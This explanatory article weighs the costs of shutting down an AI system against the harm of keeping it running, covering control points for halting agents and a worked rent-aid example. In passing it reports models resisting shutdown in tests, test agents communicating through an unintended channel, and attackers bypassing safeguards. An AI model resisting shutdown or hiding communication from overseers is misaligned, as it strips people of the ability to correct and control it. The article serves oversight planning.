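# Weighing the costs of shutting down an AI system against the damage it could cause if left running

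## What has to be weighed, and who asks for it in writing

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to decide on loans, benefits and job applications, to steer vehicles and to answer customers. Sometimes such a system turns out to harm people, or someone finds good reason to suspect that it does, and whoever runs it has to decide whether to switch it off. The decision is hard when people depend on the system and repairs are slow. Finding the fault, correcting it and testing the correction can take weeks. Keeping the system running during that time may cause more harm, but stopping it means that other people lose a service they rely on, work piles up, and the organisation has to pay for a substitute.

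Shutdown means taking a live AI system out of use, temporarily or permanently. A partial shutdown switches off some functions, users or uses while the rest keeps running. The decision usually involves both the provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring program from a software firm, the bank is the deployer and the firm is the provider. The provider is usually better able to judge what is wrong inside the software and how long a repair might take, while the deployer knows more about who relies on the output and how much of the work its own staff could take over.

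An organisation can do much of the weighing in advance and in writing. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), also known by its subtitle, the AI Assessment Catalog, probably describes that task most exactly. Most of its authors work at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for applied AI, which published the German version in July 2021 and the English translation in January 2023.

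### The requirement on shutdown scenarios

In "Shutdown scenarios", Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to identify, analyse and evaluate the situations in which a live AI application would have to stop, completely or in part. For each situation, developers document how a shutdown would affect the people involved, work processes and the organisation, and how much extra time and money it would take. They then compare these consequences with the harm that leaving the application on might cause.

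The damage to be weighed includes injury, damage to property, and violations of people's personal rights or autonomy, by which the authors mean the ability to perceive a situation and act on it. A developer therefore has to think beyond accidents, which have their own chapter elsewhere in the catalog. The authors' one example is discrimination. If an application might discriminate against people and nobody could resolve the problem immediately, the developer should write a scenario for that case. The delay matters because the harm would continue until the repair was finished, whereas a developer who can correct a fault on the spot has little to weigh.

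A scenario in this sense is a short written record with five fields:

- the setting, and the reasons for a shutdown that follow from it
- the priority of the shutdown
- the people or roles who carry it out, and how they do it
- the means of compensating for the outage
- the effects to expect for individuals or for the organisation

Developers also have to document strategies for short-term, medium-term and permanent shutdowns, as well as scenarios for switching off single functions.

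The English translation of Fraunhofer IAIS (2021) differs from the German in a few places, and two of the differences affect what a careful reader would write down. The translation has "priority" where the German has *Dringlichkeit*, which means urgency. Priority ranks one task against others, while urgency is about how soon something has to happen, which is more useful to record for a system that may be harming people. The other difference affects whose losses count. The English list of consequences ends with "organization and company", but the German has *Organisation und Gesellschaft*, and *Gesellschaft* can mean either a company or society at large. Society is the more likely reading, since "organization" already covers the company. That reading would include people who have no contact with the system, such as the landlord of a tenant whose benefit arrives late, or a shelter that takes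 in a family after an eviction. A developer who works only from the English version could fill in every field and still leave these people out.

### Where it sits in the catalog, and how far it binds

The catalog is about 160 pages long and has four steps for its readers to follow. They analyse the risks of an AI application, set objectives that are measurable where possible, list measures that serve those objectives, and finally argue that the application meets the objectives. They do this along six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each item has a label that shows where it belongs in the catalog. The shutdown requirement is labelled AC-R-TD-ME-06 because it is the sixth measure (ME) in the risk area (R) of task distribution between humans and the AI application (TD), within the dimension of autonomy and control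 (AC).

Poretschkin and colleagues put their item on shutdown scenarios under autonomy and control rather than safety, because they count the power to switch off an application, or parts of it, as a component of human supervision. They warn that an organisation can come to depend on an application so heavily that it cannot in practice shut it down, which leaves supervision in name only. For this reason, an earlier item on risk analysis in the same risk area has the developer describe the consequences of a partial or complete shutdown. The description covers whether the users would have to take over the application's tasks at short notice, and whether they could, including in the long term, since people who have stopped doing a job by hand may lose the skill. The item after the shutdown scenarios requires documentation of the technical means of switching off the whole application or single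 functions. It also requires evidence that someone has checked which other systems and business processes use those functions and has prepared measures to compensate for their loss.

In the neighbouring risk area, on informing people, the catalog also calls for telling users and affected persons what a partial or full shutdown would entail, how one can come about, and which committees and processes decide on it.

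The catalog is a guideline that organisations may adopt, not a law, and those that adopt it can still avoid the item on shutdowns in several ways. A developer first rates how much protection an application needs in each dimension, as low, medium or high, and may skip the risk areas of any dimension rated low. An application that recognises bird calls, for example, rates low for autonomy and control. Even at higher ratings, an organisation need not take every measure in the catalog, as long as the measures it takes together bring the risks down to an acceptable level. The item on shutdown scenarios is marked "Do", for documentation, while other items are marked "Te", for a test report, or "Pr", for a process that staff must follow during operation. An organisation could therefore satisfy the shutdown item with a well-argued document, even if it had never tried to do the work without the system.

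Outsiders cannot easily tell how many organisations follow the catalog. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's web page *AI Assessment Catalog*, the document is meant for developers, auditors and assessors, and the economics ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia supported its development. In its press release *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), the institute described the catalog as a kind of gold standard in Germany. It reported that numerous companies already use the catalog to assess AI systems, that it has entered international standardisation, and that MISSION KI, an initiative with funding from the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport, builds on it. The institute sells assessments, so it is describing its own product, and it gives no figures. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), by researchers elsewhere, describes the catalog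 as the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI known to its authors, but adds that its size can make it cumbersome for practitioners.

### What the requirement leaves out

The requirement gives no method for the comparison. It provides no common unit for a delayed payment, a wrong decision and a week of overtime. It also does not specify how far ahead to look, how to treat a fault that is only suspected, or what to do when the two sides come out about even. The German verb is *gegenüberstellen*, to place things opposite each other, so a page with two columns would meet the requirement. None of the five fields is specifically for the comparison, but the developer can include it under the reasons for the shutdown.

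The catalog also has no scale for priority. One developer could write "high" in that field, another "within an hour", and a third "after consulting management", and the catalog would give an assessor no basis for preferring one entry to another. The third field names those who carry out the shutdown, who may be technicians acting on someone else's order, but no field names the person who gives the order. In the chapter on conflicts between the six dimensions, Poretschkin and colleagues do call for an authority within the organisation that confirms the outcome of such weighing and takes responsibility for the remaining risks, but they do not connect that authority to the shutdown record.

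Some of this restraint is deliberate. The catalog is meant to fit every kind of application based on machine learning, and the paper argues that a threshold suitable for one would be too lax or too strict for another. That is a fair reason to leave out numbers, since a program that completes handwritten words and one that verifies signatures on contracts can make the same error with very different results. It is a weaker reason to leave out a method, because the same procedure for comparing losses can work for applications whose losses differ.

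The chapter on safety comes closest to giving a decision rule. It describes the fail-safe state, which an application enters after an error so that it can do no further damage. If entering that state could itself cause damage, the developer has to show that the strategy chosen from several "minimizes the damage". The chapter also notes that a sudden shutdown can be risky, because a threat may persist while the system does nothing. Both points also apply to slower harms such as discrimination. But minimising damage requires adding up the damages, which is difficult when the losses are of different kinds.

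In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a later paper from the same institute, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) apply the catalog's approach to foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They observe that improving a model in one dimension often makes it worse in another, for instance when measures against memorising sensitive data reduce its performance. They propose a weighted sum of measurements, with weights that depend on the risks of the particular application. This helps a developer choose and tune a model, but a shutdown decision also involves waiting times, staff costs and lost income, which depend more on the deployer's circumstances than on the model. An organisation that takes the Fraunhofer requirement seriously therefore needs its own method for weighing a shutdown.

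### An example with numbers

An invented case makes the task concrete. A city office pays emergency rent aid to households that cannot pay their rent, and it uses an AI system to decide the applications. The office is the deployer. An audit then suggests that the system wrongly refuses eligible households, most of them from one group of the population. The facts are these:

| | |
|---|---|
| Applications per week | 1,000 |
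| Applications from eligible households | 600 |
| Eligible households that the AI system wrongly refuses per week, by the audit's estimate | 60 |
| Eligible households that staff would wrongly refuse if they decided the same applications by hand | 18 |
| Applications that staff can decide by hand per week | 700 |
| Time needed for the repair | probably four weeks, possibly two or eight |

This is close to the catalog's own example of possible discrimination that nobody can resolve immediately. The case is also serious by the catalog's standards, since Poretschkin and colleagues give the highest protection rating for fairness to applications that control access to essential services.

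Applications would keep arriving if the system were shut down, and something else would have to process them. This fallback may be staff, an older program or another supplier's model. Here it is the office's caseworkers, who also make mistakes. Of 600 eligible households a week, the system wrongly refuses 60, or 10 per cent, and the caseworkers would wrongly refuse 18, or 3 per cent. The difference of 42 households a week is the excess harm, meaning the harm the system does beyond what the fallback would do. The catalog's wording does not include this subtraction. A developer who took it literally would count all 60 refusals as damage from not shutting down, although 18 would occur anyway, and would overstate the harm a shutdown would prevent by more than 40 per cent.

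The figure of 18 is based on the caseworkers getting through all 1,000 applications, but they can manage only 700. With the system off, 300 applications a week would go undecided, and the backlog would grow until the system came back or the office found more staff. The office doesn't know how long that would take, and it isn't certain that the audit is right.

It also cannot just pick the smaller of 42 and 300, because they count different things. The 42 are eligible households that the system wrongly refuses, most of them from a single group. The 300 are unanswered applications of every kind, including some from households that do not qualify for aid and some that the faulty system would have wrongly refused.

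## The ways to stop a system, in part or in full

The figure of 42 is for changing nothing and the figure of 300 is for a full stop, but the rent-aid office also has choices in between. For example, it could let the system keep approving applications while caseworkers decide every case the system would have refused. An organisation that compares only the two extremes may allow harm that a small measure would have prevented, or interrupt a service that could mostly have continued.

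### Graded responses

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five groups of measures for stopping an AI system in part or in full, which a company can combine. The paper was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and addresses companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It aims to help these companies prepare a response, because some dangers come to light only after release.

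A developer can start by blocking users it suspects of misuse, or by limiting access to people on an approved list. Anyone who still has access can use the full, unchanged model. Restricting access works when the harm comes from what particular people do with the system, but it does not protect people whom the system harms in ordinary use. The developer also has to know who its users are, which is harder when people reach the model through another company's product.

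Frequency limits slow a system down without removing any of its functions. The developer can cap the number of prompts or calls to other programs in a given time, or the number of users and applications with access. A cap can shrink a disinformation campaign, which depends on volume, but it cannot prevent the system from giving a dangerous answer to an individual prompt.

Capability restrictions remove part of what a model can do and leave the rest available to everyone. The developer can reduce how much text the model can process at once, filter out dangerous outputs such as malware, or stop customers from training the model further. It can also limit the model's autonomy, so that it still answers questions but no longer carries out tasks. Some restrictions are weaker than they look. For example, O'Brien and colleagues point out that training with human feedback only steers a model away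 from dangerous outputs and doesn't remove its ability to produce them.

A developer can forbid certain uses of a model, such as those in which a failure could cause serious harm, and permit all others. This works only if the developer knows what its customers do with the model. The developer can also offer a version limited to a single purpose, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser.

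Shutdown can be more or less complete. The developer can withdraw the model from the market, along with earlier versions if they might have the same fault. It can cut the power to the part of the data centre where the model runs. It can decommission the model, which may include deleting data and destroying equipment, and it can bar the model from returning until independent reviewers approve. After a withdrawal, customers can no longer use the model, but the developer can still run it to look for the fault, which may be impossible after decommissioning.

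Two invented cases show how a developer might choose between restricting a model and withdrawing it. In one, a developer raises the number of prompts it allows per hour, and customers use the extra capacity to build agents that work on their own. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise the government of a small country. The developer brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical fields, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the attackers and adding further restrictions. In the other case, attackers find ways past a model's safeguards faster than its developer can block them, and the model gives out instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but the attackers could break into those accounts too, so it withdraws the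 model from everyone.

In both cases the developer can spare customers who are doing nothing wrong only as long as it can separate them from the attackers. The AI company Anthropic faced the same difficulty in 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was for a partial stop, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages until 1 July, after training a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had objected to. An organisation that wants to be able to switch off part of a system has to build in a way to separate that part from the rest before the need arises.

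The framework of O'Brien and colleagues covers only models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it, although each organisation that runs a copy can stop its own. The framework is also written from the provider's point of view. A deployer usually cannot retrain a model or shorten the text it processes, but it decides which cases go to the system and what happens to the results. It can send some cases to the fallback instead, or have staff approve an output before it takes effect. The closest measure to staff approval in the framework is the limit on autonomy. Staff approval may be the most useful partial stop for systems that decide about people, because the system still does most of the work but cannot act on its results by itself.

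### Criteria for choosing a measure

Computer security teams have faced a similar choice for much longer. When an attacker gets into a network, they can shut down a machine, disconnect it or disable some of its functions. They call this containment, meaning that they keep the incident from spreading while they work out a proper repair. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US standards agency issued in its second revision in 2012, gives six criteria for choosing a containment measure:

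- the potential damage to resources, or theft of them
- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of services, including those that outsiders rely on
- the time and resources needed to carry out the measure
- its effectiveness, for example whether it contains the incident partly or fully
- its duration, for example four hours for an emergency workaround, two weeks for a temporary one, or permanently

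The guide deals with intruders, but with small changes its criteria also apply to a biased decision system. Damage then includes harm to the people the system makes decisions about. Evidence matters because a hasty repair can destroy it. If the rent-aid office's provider retrains the model without keeping a copy, nobody may be able to find out later why it refused particular households. NIST advises taking a snapshot of a compromised system before anyone alters it, and the office could likewise copy the model, its settings and its past decisions. The time criterion rules out measures that would take effect too late, such as a new filter that takes five weeks to program when the repair takes four. Duration matters because staff may be able to keep up a workaround for a month but not for a season.

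In its incident-handling guide, NIST recommends a separate containment strategy for each major type of incident, with written criteria, because the decision is much easier when the strategy already exists. It also warns against delaying containment to watch an attacker. An organisation that knows about a compromise and lets it continue may be liable if the attacker goes on to harm others. An office that keeps a suspect system running only to collect more data on its errors is in a similar position, though the people harmed are applicants.

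*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of this guide, drops most of the practical instructions on the grounds that the details change too often and vary too much for a single fixed document. In 2012 most incidents were narrow in scope and teams usually dealt with them within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition therefore treats incident response as part of managing security risks in general and arranges its advice under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

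The six criteria no longer appear as a list, but Nelson and colleagues still advise choosing a containment measure by the type of incident and how long the measure will last. They add factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on its functions and data, and the chances of recovery. They treat the need for evidence as a trade-off between getting back to normal quickly and investigating thoroughly. They also suggest letting security software, or outside firms such as cloud providers, contain some incidents automatically, as long as staff can still choose measures manually. Their advice on containment does not distinguish between partial and full containment. Anyone listing the ways to stop an AI system needs that distinction, so the 2012 list remains the better checklist, even though NIST has replaced the guide that contains it.

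### How a stop can do damage

The 2012 guide also warns that an attacker may leave a program on a machine that regularly contacts another computer and, if it gets no answer, encrypts or overwrites the hard disk. Disconnecting the machine would then trigger the damage the security team wanted to prevent. NIST concludes that nobody should assume disconnecting a machine from the network prevents further harm.

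Large industrial plants can also be dangerous to stop abruptly. A refinery or chemical reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process keeps these conditions under control. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve, the reaction may run away or the plant may release toxic gas. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, calls the alternative a sequenced shutdown, in which trained operators bring the plant down in a fixed order under written procedures. If a measured value crosses a threshold, sensors and valves bring it down automatically, with relief valves and physical barriers as a backup. Engineers commonly design the automatic part so that a loss of power also moves the plant towards safety.

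Standards for machinery distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. An operator can likewise kill a program mid-task, or stop giving it new work, let it finish what it has begun, and then switch it off. The abrupt stop is right when each further action does harm. Otherwise, the controlled stop is better because it leaves less to clean up.

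Stopping a system can also endanger others who rely on it. On a railway, a train that halts between stations may be hit by the next one. Perez cites the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, which made the guard of a stalled train walk back three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the following driver. A driver who heard a charge and then saw no signal had to treat that as a sign of danger. Programs that receive data from an AI system need a similar rule. Suppose the city's housing department has a program that reads the rent-aid decisions every night and closes the file of any tenant without an approval. If the office stops its system and tells nobody, that program will treat every undecided application as a refusal.

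The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster in Canada shows that a successful shutdown can disable a safeguard that depends on the running system. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train alone. The air brakes supplied the remaining force, but they needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, in line with the railway's instructions. With no engine running, the air pressure leaked away, and the train began to roll shortly before one in the morning. About a quarter of an hour later it derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

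Switching off the burning engine was sensible, but the train was safe only while the locomotive kept running. The people who switched it off provided nothing to replace it, and the danger grew while the train stood still. The Canadian authorities responded with rules on securing parked trains. For example, they ordered railways to protect unattended cabs from unauthorised entry and forbade them to leave locomotives unattended on a main track when coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

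### Where someone can halt an AI agent

A program that only recommends or refuses something is fairly easy to halt, because its owner can ignore its output. An AI agent is harder to halt because it carries out tasks in several steps, with little human supervision, and acts through tools such as e-mail accounts, databases and payment services. Its parts also often run on different companies' machines.

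Perez separates the model from the program that runs it. When an agent sends an email, the model only produces a request, and the program, which holds the password, carries it out. The program is conventional software, so its operator can stop it whatever the model produces, for example by withdrawing a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. Some models have resisted being switched off in tests, so the switch has to be somewhere the agent cannot access.

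Perez names six places where someone can intervene:

| Place | What a stop there achieves | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no further output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool | The program may try again, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
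| The server that runs the agent's program | The program stops | Someone can start the program again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers that run the model | The model answers no more requests | The program, with orders to its tools already on their way | Model provider |
| The processors beneath the model | The model loses its computing power | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who may acquire chips and not what they run | Chip maker or regulator |
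| The power supply | The equipment at that site stops | Effects elsewhere; the logs may suffer damage | Electricity company or data centre |

The table is not a sequence of steps, and it is not complete. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Perez counts that channel as another place where someone could have intervened.

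No single stop halts everything, and normally no single party controls all six places. A deployer can usually act fastest by cutting the connections to its own tools, because it issued the passwords. It should cut them all together, since an agent that loses one tool may complete the task with another. The deployer depends on the provider to stop the model and its servers. The provider can stop the model but may have no way of knowing what the deployer's program will do with the instructions it has already received.

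None of the six stops undoes what the agent has already done outside its own environment. Sent messages, orders, payments, and changes to records and calendars all remain. Perez therefore proposes limiting in advance what an agent can make final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, a database could keep deleted records recoverable, and a message could wait for release. The delay gives a person time to step in, but it also slows every legitimate action, and waiting is sometimes dangerous, so Perez would apply the rule only to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay. A second proposal is to keep copies of essential records where the agent has no access, and to test whether staff can restore them.

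### What "safe state" has to mean

The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to halt it "in a safe state". The Act does not define the term, and Perez found no definition in any of the forty laws, standards and company policies on AI that the article surveys. A 2026 Chinese rule on human-like chatbots comes closest. It requires a provider that stops its service because of a major security threat to store the records.

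In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply a systems-engineering method to AI agents that write code inside an AI company. The method describes a system as a set of controllers, human or technical, that use feedback from a process to keep it in a safe state. On this view, someone has to maintain and check safety both before and after a stop. The checks also have to be fast enough. Carlucci and colleagues ask, for instance, whether monitoring that lags 30 minutes behind can keep up with an agent that acts within seconds or minutes.

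Unfinished tasks are the main difficulty, because they can do harm even after the agent is off. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers in three steps: it approves an invoice, orders the payment from the bank and marks the invoice as paid. If someone stops it after the second step, the bank pays but the books still show a debt, and the employee who takes over may pay the supplier again. If the agent instead marked the invoice before ordering the payment, a stop between those steps would leave the supplier unpaid while the books showed the invoice as paid.

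For an agent, then, a safe state has to meet several conditions:

- Nothing that the agent set in motion can still act unless someone has decided to let it. This includes scheduled jobs, queued messages and automatic retries.
- Every task that the agent began has a known outcome. Someone has completed it, reversed it or handed it to a named person, with a note of how far the agent had got.
- A copy of the agent that starts up again by mistake cannot do anything, because its passwords no longer work.
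- The logs are intact and out of the agent's reach.
- The condition holds for as long as the stop may last, and does not depend on anything that someone might switch off in the meantime, as the train's brakes depended on the locomotive.

The conditions suggest that the operator should stop new tasks from coming in, hold outgoing messages and payments, save the logs, revoke the agent's passwords, end the program and then review the open tasks, in that order. If the agent is doing serious harm at that moment, the operator should revoke the passwords first, although the cleanup will then take longer.

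The quickest stop is not always the safest, even in an emergency. When the US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Letting an agent finish moving a patient database between servers, under supervision, may likewise be safer than stopping it halfway. Whoever writes the shutdown plan has to identify such tasks beforehand, because nobody can work out in a few minutes which of several hundred open tasks can be safely interrupted.

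### Listing the options

An organisation can draw up its own list of options in five steps.

1. It writes down what the system does, for whom and for which purposes, and marks every point at which an output takes effect in the world, such as a letter, a payment or an entry in a register.
2. For each function, group of users and purpose, it finds out whether anyone can switch it off separately, who can do so, and how long that takes. It strikes out whatever nobody can carry out in time.
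3. For each measure that remains, it records what stops, what continues and what takes over as the fallback.
4. It describes the safe state for that measure, including what happens to work in progress and which other systems and offices need to know.
5. It notes what the measure leaves undone, and who will deal with it.

The full stop and the decision to change nothing always belong on the list, because every partial measure needs both for comparison.

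Even large AI companies do not fully specify the second step in what they publish. Carlucci and colleagues studied the safety frameworks of frontier developers, together with related reports and laws. They found a named role with the authority to expand a model's use inside the company, but none with the authority to reduce that use or to pause the model, restrict it or redirect its work. They acknowledge that such people may exist without appearing in public documents, but a measure is of little use in a plan if no one can carry it out.

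The first step identifies four functions of the rent-aid office's system: recording applications, approving some, refusing others, and sending out letters and payment orders. The office could consider several partial measures and quickly rule out two of them.

The office could take only the households in the affected group out of the system. It would then need to know who belongs to that group, but its forms might not ask and the law might not allow it to. The measure would also miss some wrongly refused households, since the audit found that most of the 60, but not all, belong to the group. The office could instead cap the system at 300 applications a week and have caseworkers decide the other 700. That would avoid a backlog, but it would take up all the caseworkers' capacity and leave some of the system's refusals unchecked. Households would also be assigned to the faulty system by chance.

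Checking every refusal makes better use of the same caseworkers. If the system correctly refuses all 400 households that do not qualify, it produces 460 refusals a week, including the 60 wrong ones. Caseworkers who can decide 700 applications by hand can check them all, provided a check takes no longer than a fresh decision. This counts as a partial shutdown only if the system can no longer refuse applications on its own. If its refusals took effect unless a caseworker objected within a day, some would again take effect unchecked in a busy week.

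Three options remain:

| | Full stop | Staff check of every refusal | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | All decisions by the system | Refusals without a caseworker's decision | Nothing |
| What continues | Applications arrive, and caseworkers decide up to 700 a week | The system approves applications, and caseworkers decide the cases it would refuse | The system approves and refuses as before |
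| How the office does it | It stops passing applications to the system | It holds every refusal in a list before a letter goes out | It keeps the system as it is while the provider works on the repair |
| Work in progress | Half-processed applications, and letters and payment orders waiting to go out | Refusal letters waiting to go out | None |

The first two options both need a safe state, which the office can reach by handling waiting approvals and refusals differently. It sends the payment orders and approval letters, because the audit gives no reason to doubt them and the households need the money. It holds the refusal letters until a caseworker has looked at each case. It also tells the housing department that a missing decision does not mean a refusal, and saves a copy of the model and its past decisions before the provider begins the repair.

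None of the three options helps the households that the system refused before the audit. At the estimated rate, it has wrongly refused about 600 eligible households for every ten weeks it has been running, and the office has to reopen their cases separately.

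## What a shutdown costs people, work, time and money

The rent-aid office has three options left, and it needs to know what people would lose under each. Organisations that prepare for fires, floods and computer failures use a standard method called business impact analysis to work this out. An analyst takes one process and works out what the organisation and its clients lose, hour by hour or day by day, while that process is stopped. Here the analyst would look at the whole process of getting rent aid to households in time, which relies on caseworkers and a payment program as well as the AI system.

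### The analysis, step by step

The analyst first identifies who and what depends on the system by tracing each output to the people who receive it, the staff who work with it and the programs that read it. Some of these dependencies are easy to miss, since an employee can rely on a model for months without knowing its name. After the US government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies look for internal tools, sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems that called the model in the background.

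Other links exist only as habits. McCoy, in *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service*, describes a finance employee who phones a colleague before sending out the monthly report, because one division sometimes delivers its figures late. The written instructions leave out the call, so a program that followed them would send an incomplete report whenever those figures were late. A shutdown can expose the same kind of gap when staff take the work back. The office's instructions for deciding applications by hand may look complete but omit something an experienced caseworker always did, and that caseworker may have left.

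Next, the analyst identifies the fallback, which is what an organisation would do if it had to take an AI system out of use. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) borrows this step from information security. For example, judges whose sentencing software turns out to discriminate can go back to sentencing without it. The operator of self-driving cars may have to suspend the whole fleet after an accident, or limit where it drives. Galinkin thinks a social network could leave a biased image-cropping program running while fixing it.

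For any fallback, the analyst needs to know how soon it can start, how many cases it can handle, how many mistakes it makes and how long it can keep going. The office's caseworkers can start the next morning and make fewer wrong refusals than the system. They need overtime to decide 700 applications a week, though, and nobody knows whether they could keep that up for two months.

Then the office sets the maximum tolerable downtime, which is how long the interruption can last before the damage becomes unacceptable. The people who run the process have to set this limit because the IT department cannot know when a late payment leads to an eviction. Suppose the office's records show that landlords usually start eviction proceedings once aid is more than three weeks late. If caseworkers decide applications in order of arrival, the queue after T weeks holds 300 × T applications, and they get through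 700 a week. A household that joins the queue at that point waits 300 × T / 700 weeks. That is about 12 days after four weeks of shutdown and three weeks after seven, so the maximum tolerable downtime is seven weeks. The repair will probably take four weeks but could take eight.

The analyst also estimates the losses at several points in time, because they change in kind as well as in size. For a full stop, the office might write:

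| | First day | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Hardly any difference, as decisions normally take a few days | 180 eligible households without a decision | 720 eligible households without a decision, some of them borrowing to pay the rent |
| Caseworkers | Change to deciding by hand | Overtime | Tiredness, more mistakes, other duties left undone |
| Other offices | The housing department has to learn that a missing decision is not a refusal | More calls to advice centres | Landlords press for payment |

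This estimate should include only losses that the shutdown causes. The provider has to repair the system whether or not it keeps running, so the repair is not a cost of stopping. If the office pays the provider per decision, it should subtract the fees it saves while the system is off. Another common mistake is counting the same loss twice. A tenant's late fee goes to the landlord, so the office should not count both the fee and the landlord's full loss from waiting for that rent.

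Finally, the analyst counts the work of restarting. Someone has to test the repaired system, update its records and deal with whatever happened while it was off. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes a small example, caused by a fault rather than a deliberate shutdown. From 13 to 25 August, a change of settings disabled the part of a trading system that sells when a price reaches a preset limit. Other routines, which normally only reconcile the records, closed 30 positions instead. When the disabled part came back, it recorded old sell orders at the prices the trading agents had originally set. The records had to be sorted out before anyone could tell how the agents had performed. One agent had gained 9.9 percentage points with the affected trades included and lost 4.7 without them. Prices rose sharply during those 13 days, so the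 interruption may have helped some agents. An office cannot count on such luck, but it should expect to spend time reconstructing what happened while a system was off.

### Why costs often rise faster than the outage lasts

Many AI systems process a steady stream of cases. When these pile up during a shutdown, the harm grows faster than the length of the shutdown, because each extra week adds people to the queue and lengthens the wait for those already in it. By comparison, a shop that closes for four days instead of two loses about twice as many sales.

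The rent-aid office can work this out. Its backlog grows by 300 applications a week, and if the backlog has the same mix as the applications as a whole, 180 of these come from eligible households. The office estimates that each week of waiting harms such a household by €150, for example through late fees, expensive loans or meals it goes without. In the first week of a full stop, 180 eligible households wait, at a cost of 180 × 150 = €27,000. In the second week 360 wait, at a cost of €54,000, and in the third week 540, at a cost of €81,000. Adding up the weeks from 1 to T gives 27,000 × T(T + 1)/2. Overtime adds €30,000 a week, so the total in euros is

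13,500 × T(T + 1) + 30,000 × T

| Length of the shutdown | Eligible households waiting at the end | Harm from waiting | Overtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 180 | €27,000 | €30,000 | €57,000 |
| 2 weeks | 360 | €81,000 | €60,000 | €141,000 |
| 4 weeks | 720 | €270,000 | €120,000 | €390,000 |
| 8 weeks | 1,440 | €972,000 | €240,000 | €1,212,000 |

An eight-week shutdown costs about three times as much as a four-week one, so the office should not base its estimate only on the most likely repair time. If it assigns a 25% chance to two weeks, 50% to four weeks and 25% to eight weeks, the average cost is about €533,000, compared with €390,000 for the most likely case. The average is higher because a long repair adds far more to the cost than a short one saves.

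For simplicity, the formula treats a household that applies on Friday as if it had waited since Monday. If the households that apply during a week wait half of it on average, the harm from waiting over four weeks falls from €270,000 to €216,000. The formula also leaves out the time after the restart. At the end of a four-week shutdown, 1,200 applications are undecided, 720 of them from eligible households, and the office has to clear them while new ones come in. If the whole backlog had to wait one more week, that would cost another €108,000. Clearing the backlog would add to the €390,000 by an amount that depends on how many staff the office can assign to it.

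The €150 figure is an average applied equally to every week, but a household's losses can rise sharply as a delay continues. Many households can cover one week from savings, but few can cover six, and an eviction costs a family far more than the weeks of delay that led to it. Other organisations face similar thresholds. A manufacturer may have parts in stock for ten days, and a contract may impose a penalty from the fifteenth day. Staff can work long hours for a while before they fall ill or resign, and customers who have gone elsewhere may not return.

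Costs can also grow more slowly than the length of the outage if people find another way to do the work. The measured evidence, mostly about programmers, shows some of this.

### What programmers lost when ChatGPT and other services went away

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Researchers could then compare programmers in Italy with similar programmers in countries where ChatGPT remained available. If the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the ban and then changed only in Italy, the ban was the likely cause. All three studies described here use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code.

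*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that users who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely to publish a finished version of a program in the first two business days of the shutdown. The drop soon disappeared. Overall GitHub activity showed no systematic change, either for these users or for those without an organisation. Programmers seem to have postponed their releases and continued with the rest of their work.

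Two later studies reached different results. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds that experienced programmers produced as much as before, with small losses in routine tasks such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce any output in the first two business days, and the quality of their work rose, though the effect shrank afterwards. *Beyond Code* (2025), which covers the whole ban, finds that developers in Italy were 6.4 per cent less productive while it lasted and returned to their earlier level afterwards.

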